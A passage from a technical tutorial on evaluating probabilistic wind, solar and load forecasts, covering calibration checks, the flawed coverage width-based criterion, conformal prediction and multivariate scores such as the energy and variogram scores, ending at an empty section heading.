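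Forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so the method pools similar ones. It sorts the hours by forecast quantile and starts with each hour as its own group. Whenever one group's outcome quantile is higher than the next group's, it merges the two and recalculates. It stops when the outcome quantiles no longer fall as the forecast quantile rises. The method doesn't require the evaluator to choose bins, but it imposes the same ordering constraint that Arnold and colleagues used to split the CRPS.

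### How much unevenness is chance

No histogram from real data is perfectly flat. With perfect forecasts, 500 independent hours and ten bins, each bin should hold 50 values on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.7, and only about nine bins in ten will hold between 39 and 61. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also describe a reliability index, which adds up the absolute differences between the observed and ideal shares. In this example, chance alone gives an index of about 0.11, so a small positive value does not indicate a fault.

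Coverage is just as uncertain in small samples. Over 30 independent days, a perfect 80% interval for noon has a 93% chance of covering between 20 and 27 outcomes. Observed coverage anywhere from 67% to 90% is therefore unsurprising after one month.

Gneiting and Resin simulate consistency bands for reliability diagrams. They draw artificial outcomes from the forecast distributions, which makes the forecasts calibrated by construction, and recompute the diagram. After many repetitions, the range of the simulated curves shows how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray from the diagonal. If only one quantile is available, they resample the past errors instead, which assumes that the errors do not depend on the forecast level. This assumption fits wind power poorly, because errors are small when the forecast is near zero or full capacity and large in between.

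Bands that assume independent hours are too narrow for hourly energy data. If all the errors within a day moved together, 500 hours would count as only 21 independent observations, and the standard deviation of a bin's share would rise from 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points. Hamill advised testing only samples far enough apart in time and space to be independent. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) shows the distortion that dependence causes, using temperature and wind speed forecasts for 90 stations across the United States. An evaluator can plot one hour of the day at a time, which removes the dependence within a day, or resample whole days when simulating the bands.

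### Why a flat histogram is not enough

Gneiting and colleagues tested four forecasters in a simulation. On each of 10,000 occasions, the simulation draws a number μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and the same standard deviation. The number μ can represent the current state of the weather.

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution.
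- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but blends the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after an example in his paper, hands each task at random to one of three students. One is always too high by 0.5, one is always too low by 0.5, and the third is unbiased but issues a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

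All four PIT histograms looked essentially flat.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The climatological forecaster is calibrated but uninformative, with intervals 41% wider than the ideal ones. Hamill's forecaster issues the wrong distribution every time, yet its PIT histogram is almost flat, because the U shape from the two biased students and the hump from the third cancel almost exactly. The cumulative distribution of its PIT values differs from the ideal by at most 0.0032, which is too little to detect in any realistic sample of energy data.

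The four forecasts differ in interval width and CRPS, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend that comparative studies routinely report sharpness and proper scores.

### Calibration under particular conditions

Splitting the sample also reveals that Hamill's forecaster is miscalibrated. The occasions with a stated variance of 1.69 give a hump-shaped PIT histogram, and the others give a U-shaped one. Conditional calibration means that the stated probabilities hold within such groups as well as on average. Gneiting and Resin call a forecast auto-calibrated if, among all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Auto-calibration implies a flat PIT histogram, but the converse is false.

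A climatological forecast passes even this test. Because it never changes, all the hours fall into one group, and the outcomes in that group follow the stated distribution. The evaluator can detect its shortcomings only by grouping the hours by something other than the forecast, such as the weather. A solar climatology that pools all daylight hours has the right distribution overall, but its PIT values cluster near 0 just after sunrise and near 1 on clear days at noon.

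Useful groupings for checking the calibration of load, wind and solar forecasts are the hour of the day, the season, the weather situation and the forecast level. A prediction interval for solar output with the same width all day might average 80% coverage but contain 95% of outcomes in the morning and evening and only 65% around midday. A grid operator who used it to set reserves would buy too much in the morning and too little for midday.

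Hours must be grouped using only information available when the forecast was issued. Grouping them by outcome makes even a perfectly calibrated forecast look biased, because the hours with the highest output are largely those in which output was higher than expected.

Splitting a year of forecasts by hour and season also leaves little data in each group, with about 91 days in each of the 96 groups. The coverage of a perfect 80% interval has a standard deviation of about four percentage points in each group, and about five of the 96 groups will fall outside a 95% band by chance. A run of neighbouring hours that all miss in the same direction deserves more attention than one bad group, but because those hours share the same weather, such a run can also occur by chance.

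### Coverage and width of intervals

Gneiting and colleagues applied these checks to three methods of forecasting wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border between Oregon and Washington. They evaluated 5,136 forecasts of hourly average wind speed, issued two hours ahead between May and November 2003. The persistence method added each of its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed. An autoregressive model, which predicts from recent values at the site, gave each forecast as a bell curve. The regime-switching model also used measurements from two other weather stations and adjusted to the prevailing type of weather.

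| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 m/s | 1.12 m/s |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The coverage of one interval is a weak check of a whole distribution. The autoregressive model's 90% interval has the coverage closest to 90%, but its 50% interval contains more than half of the observations, and its PIT histogram has a hump. The regime-switching model's coverage is 1.6 percentage points below 90%, which is probably more than chance in a sample of this size, but its intervals are 19% narrower than the autoregressive model's and its CRPS is the lowest.

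Average width can also be misleading because good intervals vary in width with the weather. Gneiting and colleagues therefore plot how much the widths vary. The persistence intervals varied most in width, even though their average coverage was close to the target.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Many wind and load papers combine coverage and width in a single number, the coverage width-based criterion or CWC, which Khosravi and co-authors introduced for intervals from neural networks. Let w be the average width as a share of the range of the data, c the achieved coverage and 1 − α the promised coverage. Then

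CWC = w if c ≥ 1 − α,

CWC = w (1 + exp[η(1 − α − c)]) if c < 1 − α.

The constant η, often 50, sets the penalty for insufficient coverage. The score is flawed because it multiplies this penalty by the interval's width. An interval of zero width covers almost nothing, so its penalty factor is very large, but the product is still zero, and a forecaster who issues a single arbitrary value every hour gets a perfect score.

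In *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018) examined a training loss with the same multiplicative form and found that, in practice, neural networks occasionally shrank all their intervals to zero. The researchers replaced the product with a sum and counted only the width of intervals that contained the outcome.

The CWC can rank forecasts wrongly even when coverage is exactly right, as Pinson and Tastu (2014) showed in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*. Suppose output lies between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², so that values near the two ends are most likely. The optimal 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, and its CWC equals its width, 0.966. A rival forecaster issues the full range from 0 to 1 in a random 90% of hours and the single value 0.5 in the rest. These intervals also cover 90%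 of outcomes but contain no information. Their average width is only 0.9, so their CWC is better. The interval score, which is proper, gives the opposite ranking, with an expected score of 0.98 for the optimal interval and 1.65 for the rival.

Pinson and Tastu concluded that the CWC is not a valid basis for ranking interval forecasts. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in a short note, *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*, in which they analysed how the criterion had affected their published intervals and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate prediction intervals.

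Later papers changed the formula. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a study of wind power, adds a small constant so that the score is no longer zero when the width is zero. *Computation of Ultra-Short-Term Prediction Intervals of the Power Prosumption* (2023) uses a different penalty but still multiplies it by the width. Such changes don't fix the problem in Pinson and Tastu's example, where both sets of intervals have the same average coverage and the uninformative set is narrower. Any criterion that uses only average coverage and average width, and rewards narrowness, will score the uninformative set better.

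The criterion still has defenders. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared calibration measures on real, synthetic and deliberately miscalibrated data. They named the CWC one of the two most dependable, while noting that it reaches its minimum at zero width. Their benchmark examined how consistently the measures ranked calibration across datasets, not whether they were proper. A measure can do well on ordinary forecasts and still reward a forecaster who exploits it.

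The Stateline results suggest that the choice matters for ordinary forecasts too. With η = 50 and widths in metres per second, the CWC is 6.6 for the autoregressive model, 17.1 for the regime-switching model and 18.7 for persistence. The autoregressive model has by far the lowest score because its coverage is just above 90%, where the penalty disappears. A drop from 90.0% to 89.9% would have more than doubled its score, although a difference that small is well within sampling error. Coverage and width are more useful when reported separately, with the interval score used to rank the forecasters.

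### Recalibration and conformal prediction

If the PIT histogram of past forecasts is clearly not flat, a forecaster can correct for it. Let R(p) be the share of past PIT values at or below p; the recalibrated distribution is then R(F(y)). For the narrow forecast with a standard deviation of 0.75, only 83.2% of outcomes fall below the stated 90% quantile, and 90% fall below the stated 95.6% quantile. The forecaster therefore relabels the 95.6% quantile as the 90% quantile. The correction has to be estimated from data that precede the test period, or the result will look better than it is. Recalibration also corrects calibration only on average. Hamill's forecaster already has a flat histogram, so recalibration would leave all three students' errors in place.

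Conformal prediction adjusts intervals in a similar way and comes with a guarantee for finite samples. A common version starts from two forecast quantiles, l and u, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each of n past hours that the forecaster did not use to fit the model, compute s = max(l − y, y − u). This is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval, and it is negative if the outcome fell inside.
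2. Sort the n values and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it Q.
3. Issue the interval from l − Q to u + Q for the next hour.

With 99 past hours and a coverage target of 80%, Q is the 80th smallest value. If Q is 4 MW, a forecast interval from 20 to 80 MW becomes 16 to 84 MW. A negative Q narrows the interval.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new hour is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its miss distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the 80th smallest past value. This holds for any forecasting model, but a poor model will have wide intervals.

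The guarantee holds only on average, over all the hours and all the past samples that might have occurred. With any one set of 99 past hours, the true coverage typically differs from 80% by about four points. The guarantee also does not apply separately to noon, winter or cloudy days. A forecaster can calibrate each group on its own, but with fewer past hours for each.

Energy forecasters have combined the method with quantile regression in applications from 2022, 2024 and 2026, which Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) list in *Beyond Point Forecasts*. They also compared probabilistic methods on several kinds of data. No method was always best, and the preferred model could change substantially depending on whether they judged by calibration, sharpness, accuracy or the computing required.

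Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a power system. Suppose a region's solar capacity grows by 20% after the calibration period and the forecast errors, in MW, grow in proportion. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval that used to cover 80% of outcomes now covers 71%. Dividing output by installed capacity removes most of this effect for large solar farms with known capacity. This is harder to do for rooftop panels, because the grid operator may know their total capacity only approximately.

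Load growth shifts the forecast errors rather than widening their spread. If demand rises above the forecasts by half a standard deviation of the error, coverage falls from 80% to 75%. Demand then exceeds the upper limit of the interval 22% of the time, up from 10%, and falls below the lower limit 4% of the time. The five-point loss of coverage therefore greatly understates the added risk for an operator who buys reserves against shortages.

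Forecasters can limit the effect of drift by calibrating on a moving window of recent weeks, although a short window contains few hours and may come from a different season. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the nominal coverage after every outcome. With a target of 80% and a step size of 0.01, a miss raises the nominal coverage for the next hour by 0.8 percentage points and a hit lowers it by 0.2. These adjustments balance when one hour in five is a miss, so average coverage returns to 80% in the long run even under drift. But the intervals widen only after the misses have begun, which is too late to help where a reserve has already proved too small.

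## Scores for whole trajectories

Suppose the wind farm in the two-hour example produces 80 MW in both hours. Set A includes this trajectory as one of its two scenarios, but set B does not. Both sets still have a CRPS of 15 MW in each hour, because the CRPS for an hour depends only on that hour's marginal distribution, which is the same in both sets. Hourly pinball losses and logarithmic scores have the same limitation, and more days of data would not remove it. To tell the sets apart, an evaluator has to compare the scenarios with the whole observed trajectory, or with a quantity that combines several of its hours.

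Below, y is an observed trajectory with d values, for example 24 for one site over a day or 240 for ten sites. X and X′ are independent trajectories drawn from the forecast.

### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery extended the CRPS to trajectories by replacing the distance between two numbers with the distance between two vectors:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The distance ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. With a single value, the formula is the CRPS again.

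In set A, the scenario (20, 20) is √(60² + 60²) = 84.9 MW away from the observed (80, 80), and the other scenario matches it exactly, so the average distance is 42.4 MW. The two scenarios are also 84.9 MW apart, so half the average distance over the four ordered pairs is 21.2 MW, and the energy score is 42.4 − 21.2 = 21.2 MW. In set B, both scenarios are 60 MW from the observation. The deduction for spread is the same, so the score is 60 − 21.2 = 38.8 MW.

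The energy score is strictly proper as long as the expected distances are finite, as they always are for plants with limited capacity. A more general version raises each distance to a power β between 0 and 2, though β = 1 is the common choice (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*). β must be below 2 because at β = 2 the formula reduces to the squared distance between the forecast mean and the observation. Sets A and B, which both have a mean of 50 MW in each hour, would then tie again.

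Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, show the same contrast between hourly and joint scores on real data. They forecast monthly airline passenger numbers a year ahead with three versions of one model, in which successive errors were independent, moved together or moved in opposite directions. The average CRPS was 28.3 for all three, while the energy scores were 121, 197 and 203 respectively.

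### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to target the dependence structure. It compares the differences between pairs of values in the observed trajectory with the differences that the forecast led one to expect:

VS_p(F, y) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij ( |y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p )².

The order p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2, and the weights w_ij are zero or positive. With p = 0.5 and all weights equal to 1, set A scores 0, because output is the same in both hours in every scenario and in the observation. In set B, the two hours always differ by 60 MW, while the observed difference is 0, so each ordered pair contributes (√60 − 0)² = 60. The two ordered pairs (hour 1 with 2, and 2 with 1) give a total of 120.

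The forecaster who drew the two hours independently falls between A and B under every joint score:

| Forecast | CRPS in each hour | Energy score | Variogram score, p = 0.5 | CRPS of the two-hour total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 15 MW | 21.2 MW | 0 | 30 MWh |
| Independent hours | 15 MW | 25.6 MW | 30 | 37.5 MWh |
| Set B | 15 MW | 38.8 MW | 120 | 60 MWh |

The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. If someone adds 20 MW to every value in set A, the scenarios become (40, 40) and (100, 100), but the differences between hours are still zero and so is the score. Alexander and colleagues point out that any bias that is the same for all components cancels out. The energy score penalises the shift on average. If set A is the truth, the shifted set scores 21.2 MW when the farm produces 80 MW in both hours, because 80 lies between its two scenarios, but 49.5 MW when the farm produces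 20 MW in both. Its expected score is therefore 35.4 MW, compared with 21.2 MW for the true set.

The score can fail to penalise errors other than a constant bias. It uses absolute differences, so a forecaster who is certain of a rise from 20 to 80 MW gets a perfect 0 when output falls from 80 to 20 MW. It also uses only the average of |X_i − X_j|^p, so at p = 1 forecasting a certain change of 30 MW gets the same score as forecasting equal chances of no change and a 60 MW change.

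### The Dawid–Sebastiani and logarithmic scores

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ:

DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The first term penalises wide forecasts, and the second penalises the error, but less in directions where the forecast variance is large. The score is proper, but not strictly proper, because any two forecasts with the same means and covariances get the same score.

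The score cannot be computed for sets A and B themselves. In each set one hour determines the other exactly, so det Σ is zero and Σ has no inverse. Σ is invertible for a forecast that gives two thirds of the probability to set A's scenarios and one third to set B's. When the farm produces 80 MW in both hours, this forecast scores 15.0, a forecast that treats the hours as independent scores 15.6, and one that gives two thirds to set B and one third to set A scores 16.5.

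Nearly singular matrices also cause practical problems, because dividing by a variance close to zero magnifies small errors. In the airline example, the Dawid–Sebastiani score was 96 for one model with independent errors and about 684,000 for the version whose errors moved together, while the energy score rose by only 63%.

The multivariate logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast joint density and y is the observed trajectory. It is strictly proper among forecasts that have a density. For multivariate normal forecasts, it equals half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus a constant. In the two-hour example, which has probabilities instead of densities, the scores are −log ½ = 0.69 for set A, −log ¼ = 1.39 for independent hours and infinity for set B. If the forecast is a set of scenarios, the density must first be approximated from them, as in the single-hour case. Ziel and Berk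 warn that such approximations lose efficiency as the number of dimensions grows.

### Scoring the hourly distributions and the copula separately

An evaluator can also score the marginal distributions and the copula separately. Ziel and Berk multiply the two results:

MCS = (copula score) × (a₁ CRPS₁ + … + a_d CRPS_d),

where the a's are positive weights for the hours. For the copula score, they convert each observed value to its PIT, u = F(y), and apply the energy score or the variogram score to the vector of u's and the forecast's copula.

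Ziel and Berk multiply the two scores because the hourly CRPS is in MW and the copula score has no unit. If they added them, switching from MW to kW would make the CRPS term a thousand times larger and could change the ranking. Multiplying works only if both scores are positive. The copula version of the Dawid–Sebastiani score can be negative (it was about −26 in the airline example), and multiplying by a negative score would reward a larger CRPS. Ziel and Berk therefore call that combination useless in applications.

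The marginal-copula score is strictly proper if its marginal and copula scores are both strictly proper and the marginal distributions are continuous. With the energy score as the copula score, these conditions hold in many applications. But wind and solar output are often exactly zero, so their marginal distributions are not continuous, and Ziel and Berk's result then guarantees only propriety, not strict propriety.

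The values u = F(y) should also come from the true marginal distributions, which nobody knows. If the evaluator uses the forecaster's marginals and they are too wide, the u's cluster around 0.5, and the wrong forecast can get a better copula score than the true one. To correct this, Ziel and Berk rank the u's for each hour over all N test days and replace each u with (2R − 1)/(2N), where R is its rank. With 100 days, the values become 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. A day's score then depends on which other days are in the test.

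Forecasters who only want to train a model can fit the hourly distributions and the correlations between hours separately, each with its own proper score, so they don't need to weight one score against the other. In *A Data-driven Dynamic Temporal Correlation Modeling Framework for Renewable Energy Scenario Generation*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) first fit the hourly quantiles of wind and solar output by minimising pinball loss. They then transform past outcomes into normal variables, as for a Gaussian copula, and fit a correlation matrix that varies with the weather forecast by minimising a multivariate normal logarithmic score.

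### What the scores cost to compute

| Score | Strictly proper? | Approximate work for M scenarios of d values |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes | M²d/2, or Md with a shortcut |
| Variogram | No | Md²/2 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | No | Md² + d³, with more than d scenarios |
| Logarithmic | Yes | Depends on the model, which must supply a density |
| Marginal-copula | With an energy copula score and continuous marginals | One CRPS per hour, a ranking and the copula score |

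The energy score takes a lot of computation because it compares every scenario with every other. Ziel and Berk suggest comparing each scenario only with the next few in the list. In their simulations with 16,384 scenarios, they used just the next one, which reduced the number of distances from 134 million to 16,384. This shortcut relies on the scenarios being independent draws in random order, so it would fail on a sorted list.

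The computation needed for the variogram score depends more on the number of values than on the number of scenarios. A solar forecast by Zhang and colleagues has 18,048 values (376 farms over 48 hours) and 200 scenarios. A full energy score takes about 360 million subtractions, while a full variogram score takes about 33 billion because it averages over the scenarios for each of 163 million pairs of values. The Dawid–Sebastiani score would need more than 18,048 scenarios just for the sample covariance matrix to have an inverse.

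### Order, weights and scale

A higher order p gives large differences more influence on the variogram score. Suppose output is constant over two hours. At p = 0.5, a forecast change of 60 MW then adds 10 times as much to the score as a change of 6 MW. The ratio is 100 at p = 1 and 10,000 at p = 2.

The order p can affect a study's conclusion. In *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts*, Ben Bouallègue, Heppelmann and colleagues (2015) compared wind speed scenarios at seven stations in and around Germany over three months. They corrected the hourly distributions of a 20-member weather ensemble and rebuilt the trajectories in two ways. One method reordered the corrected values to match the ranks of the original members, and the other also used the correlation of past errors. The scenarios that used past errors scored significantly better than the raw ensemble at p = 0.5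 and kept a clear advantage at p = 1. But at p = 1, the scenarios from reordering alone scored slightly worse than the raw ensemble. Their rapid hour-to-hour fluctuations were about twice as large as those observed.

The weights determine how much each pair of values counts. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) presents an R package that sets every weight to 1 by default. Over 21 hours, only 20 of the 210 pairs are neighbouring hours, so equal weights give hour-to-hour changes less than a tenth of the total weight. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues were interested in rapid changes, so they weighted each pair by one over the squared time lag, which gives neighbouring hours about two thirds of the total.

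*Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (Golestaneh, Pinson and Gooi, 2016) tries both equal weights and weights given by the past correlation between each pair, for three neighbouring solar installations. The argument for correlation weights is that weakly related pairs contribute mostly noise. Whatever weights they choose, evaluators should fix them before seeing the forecasts and outcomes, because weights that depend on either can make the score improper.

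In solar forecasts, the difference between output at noon and at midnight is just the output at noon. With 12 dark hours in a day, 144 of the 276 pairs of hours combine a dark hour with a light one, and these pairs measure the level of output rather than how it changes over the day. They let the variogram score detect a daytime bias that would cancel out in differences between daylight hours. An evaluator who wants to judge only the dependence between daylight hours should leave out the night hours.

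Sites of different capacity raise a similar problem. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 20 MW at a 100 MW farm and by 5 MW at a 10 MW farm. The distance between forecast and outcome is √(20² + 5²) = 20.6 MW, and a perfect forecast for the small farm would lower it only to 20 MW. If each output is first divided by capacity, the distance is 0.54, and a perfect forecast for the small farm would lower it to 0.20. Scaling changes the variogram score even more. If both farms run at half capacity, their outputs differ by 45 MW before scaling and by zero afterwards.

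The effect is large in real portfolios. The solar farms in Zhang and colleagues' data average about 5 MW, and the largest has 138 MW. When output is measured in MW, the same relative error adds more than 800 times as much to the squared distance at the largest farm as at an average one. A grid operator may want this weighting, because it has to replace the missing megawatts. A study comparing forecasting methods across sites would do better to scale by capacity.

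For similar errors, the energy score grows roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the number of time steps in the trajectory. Scores for 24-hour and 48-hour trajectories are therefore not comparable unless the evaluator divides them by √d, as Ziel and Berk do for their copula version of the score.

### Hours, sites or sums

A simpler approach is to calculate one number from each trajectory and apply the ordinary CRPS to it. The CRPS of the two-hour total, for example, is twice as high for set B as for set A. This score takes little computation and is easy to explain, and it suits a user who cares only about the total, such as the owner of a large reservoir.

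The CRPS of the total does not depend on how the energy is distributed over the hours. A forecast of (40, 0) and (100, 60) would have the same two totals as set A, 40 and 160 MWh, and the same CRPS of 30 MWh, even though it predicts a drop of 40 MW that did not occur. The energy score of this forecast is 37.7 MW, nearly as bad as set B's, and its variogram score is 80. In the German wind study, the results for the daily mean closely resembled those for the energy score, while the results for the day's largest upward ramp resembled those for the variogram score with p = 1. The choice between these two summaries would therefore have changed the conclusion about the simple reordering.

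Sums are also how large studies keep the cost down. Zhang and colleagues computed the variogram score only on output summed over all sites, which leaves 48 values and 1,128 pairs, and on each site's output summed over time, which leaves 70,500 pairs for the solar farms. They calculated the energy score both for the full set of values and for the summed output. (Their "energy distance" is twice the energy score, so their figures need halving before comparison with other studies.)

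They generated wind scenarios with and without a Gaussian copula. For one linear model, the copula improved the energy score of total output by 18% but changed the score over all 286 farms by less than 0.1%. When a forecaster draws each farm independently, errors at different farms largely cancel in the sum, so the forecast spread of the total is far too narrow. The energy score is more sensitive to this error in spread than to the missing dependence between farms. Across the four models, the copula reduced the variogram score of total wind output by 2% to 14%.

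Sums discard information as well. Too much output in the west and too little in the east can leave the total unchanged and still overload a transmission line. Neither kind of sum shows which farm a weather front reaches first. Ziel and Berk recommend also scoring small subsets, such as hours 1 and 2, then hours 2 and 3, to show where along the horizon a forecast goes wrong.

### Scores built from transformed and scale-separated forecasts

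Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) describe the general principle behind many of these choices in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*. If an evaluator applies the same transformation to the forecast and the observation, then scores the result with a proper score, the combined score is still proper, and so is a sum of several such scores with non-negative weights. The variogram score, for example, is a weighted sum of squared errors for the transformed quantities |x_i − x_j|^p, and the CRPS of the total transforms each trajectory into its sum. These scores are often not strictly proper, because most useful transformations discard information. Adding any strictly proper score with a positive weight makes the combined score strictly proper.

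Transformations can also emphasise particular outcomes, as in a variogram score from *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022). If an evaluator replaces every output above 10 MW with 10 MW, for instance, only differences that involve low output affect the score. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) also lists versions of the energy score that replace the distance with a Gaussian or an inverse multiquadric function of it. These functions level off, so the evaluator has to choose a suitable scale. With a standard Gaussian function and outputs in MW, a scenario 10 MW from the observation is penalised practically as much as one 60 MW away.

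Weather forecasters have recently taken these ideas further in training machine-learned models. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared several constructions for global fields of wind, temperature and pressure:

- A neighbourhood energy score covers each grid point and its nearest neighbours, then averages over all points. Two forecasts that differ only in long-range dependence can tie, so the researchers add the global energy score with a weight of 0.1, which makes the total strictly proper.
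- Edge scores apply the CRPS or the energy score to signed differences between neighbouring points. Unlike the variogram score, they distinguish a rise from a fall, but they still need a partner that scores the level.
- Multi-scale scores smooth each field to different degrees, split it into coarse and fine components and score each component.
- Spectral scores break the field into waves. Scoring only the size of each wave ignores its position, so a pattern in the wrong place can still score well.

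In the two-hour example, the multi-scale approach uses the mean of the two hours as the coarse component and each hour's deviation from that mean as the fine component. The CRPS for set A is 15 MW for the mean and 0 for the deviations, while for set B it is 30 MW and 15 MW. An ordinary CRPS therefore distinguishes the sets when it is applied to each component instead of each hour.

In Lang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the ordinary CRPS or the global energy score reproduced small-scale variability poorly, and every scale-aware loss improved it. The weights on the different scales mattered at least as much as how the loss was constructed, and the choice between multivariate scores mattered less. The models were small and used a coarse grid of about one degree, so larger ones may behave differently. A neighbourhood score needs only a list of which points are neighbours, not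 a regular grid. A forecaster could draw up such a list for a few hundred wind farms, and the researchers suggest extending the score to neighbouring hours.

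## Which errors the trajectory scores detect

Even under a strictly proper score, the difference in expected score between the true distribution and a wrong forecast may be too small to detect in a realistic test. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether the energy score has this weakness when only the forecast's dependence structure is wrong.

### The case against the energy score

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, simulated 1,000 outcomes from a bivariate normal distribution. They compared a forecast that matched the true distribution with forecasts that had the wrong mean, variance or correlation. For each incorrect forecast, they measured how much higher its average score was, as a percentage of the true forecast's score.

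Errors in the mean had by far the largest effect on the energy score, on a scale about 50 times that for errors in the variance, although some of the mean errors tested were many standard deviations wide. Errors in correlation had very little effect. In the worst case, the two components are perfectly correlated and a forecaster treats them as independent, which raises the expected score by only 7.4%. When the true correlation was 0.8, every incorrect correlation tested raised the score by less than 4%, and a forecast of 0.4 raised it by less than 2%. Overstating the correlation also raised the score more steeply than understating it, so forecasters had little reason to stop assuming independence.

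Pinson and Tastu derived the same limit for longer trajectories. If d normal components with standard deviation σ are perfectly correlated, the true forecast has an expected energy score of σ√(d/π). Ignoring the correlation raises this score by a percentage that grows with d but stays below 15%. The 15% limit applies only to normal distributions. In the two-hour example, treating the hours as independent when set A is true raises the expected score by 21%.

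They also warned that sampling error could hide such small differences. In one of their wind power studies, each trajectory had 645 values, and scoring a year of hourly forecasts took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores, even with only 10 scenarios per forecast.

### Ziel and Berk's reply

Ziel and Berk repeated the experiment with 16,384 scenarios per forecast and 512 outcomes, and found the same pattern. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast used 0.3, the energy score rose by about 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. But they argued that these percentages are a poor guide to which score best identifies the wrong forecast, because they don't account for how much each score varies by chance.

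A score that changes by a smaller percentage can still detect an error more clearly. For example, suppose a wrong forecast raises one score from 100 to 105, and the daily difference in score between the wrong and correct forecasts has a standard deviation of 10. The same forecast raises another score from 100 to 125, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of 100. After 100 independent days, the mean difference is five standard errors from zero for the first score and only 2.5 for the second.

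Ziel and Berk compared the scores using the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is the average score difference divided by its standard error. When the true correlation was zero, the statistic for the energy score reached about 4 at forecast correlations of −0.5 or below and 0.4 or above. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal data especially well, reached this level at −0.4 and 0.4. The variogram score reached it at −0.5 and 0.6, though it did better when the true correlation was high.

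They also compared different kinds of error, scaled to be equally serious by the logarithmic score. The true correlation was 0.71, and the incorrect forecasts of it were 0 and 0.89. With 256 outcomes, the average statistics for the energy score ranged from about 3 to 8 across all the errors in mean, variance and correlation. Those for the variogram score ranged from 3 to 9, but it did not detect an equal shift in both means, as its formula implies.

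A third experiment imitated a household where someone showers once each morning, at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, so load peaks in exactly one of the three hours. A forecast that has the right distribution for each hour but treats the hours as independent gives a 30% chance of no shower and a 4% chance of three. With only 32 mornings, the energy score distinguished the true forecast from all seven wrong ones, with average statistics of at least about 4. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to distinguish the true forecast from some of the wrong ones.

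Ziel and Berk concluded that the energy score performed best overall. But their simulated trajectories had at most nine values, and most of their experiments used thousands of scenarios, far more than a weather ensemble provides.

### A test with realistic models

Alexander and colleagues fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each data set. They used each model in turn to generate the outcomes, so they knew which forecast was right. Their discrimination measure divides each model's average score by the true model's and averages these ratios, so a value of 1 means the score does not separate the wrong models from the true one. They also counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. The error rates below are for the case where the true model's correlations changed over time.

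| Score | Discrimination measure | Wrong model beat the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.23 | 39–42% |
| Variogram, order 0.5 | 2.79 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, order 1 | 5.30 | 39–42% |
| Variogram, order 2 | 78.13 | 50–54% |

Order 2 has the highest discrimination measure and the worst error rate. On some dates it ranked a wrong model first even after averaging over 5,000 outcomes. At this order, a few extreme outcomes dominate the average.

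These results support Ziel and Berk's argument that a large change in a score can be mostly noise, but not their preference for the energy score. The variogram score of order 0.5 had the lowest error rate. With 100 outcomes, the energy score sometimes ranked any of three wrong models above the true one, while the variogram scores of order 0.5 and 1 mainly made this error with the true model's closest rival. However, the experiment did not test dependence alone, because the models also differed in their marginal distributions and in how much past data they used, and only one let the dependence change over time.

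### How often a score finds the error

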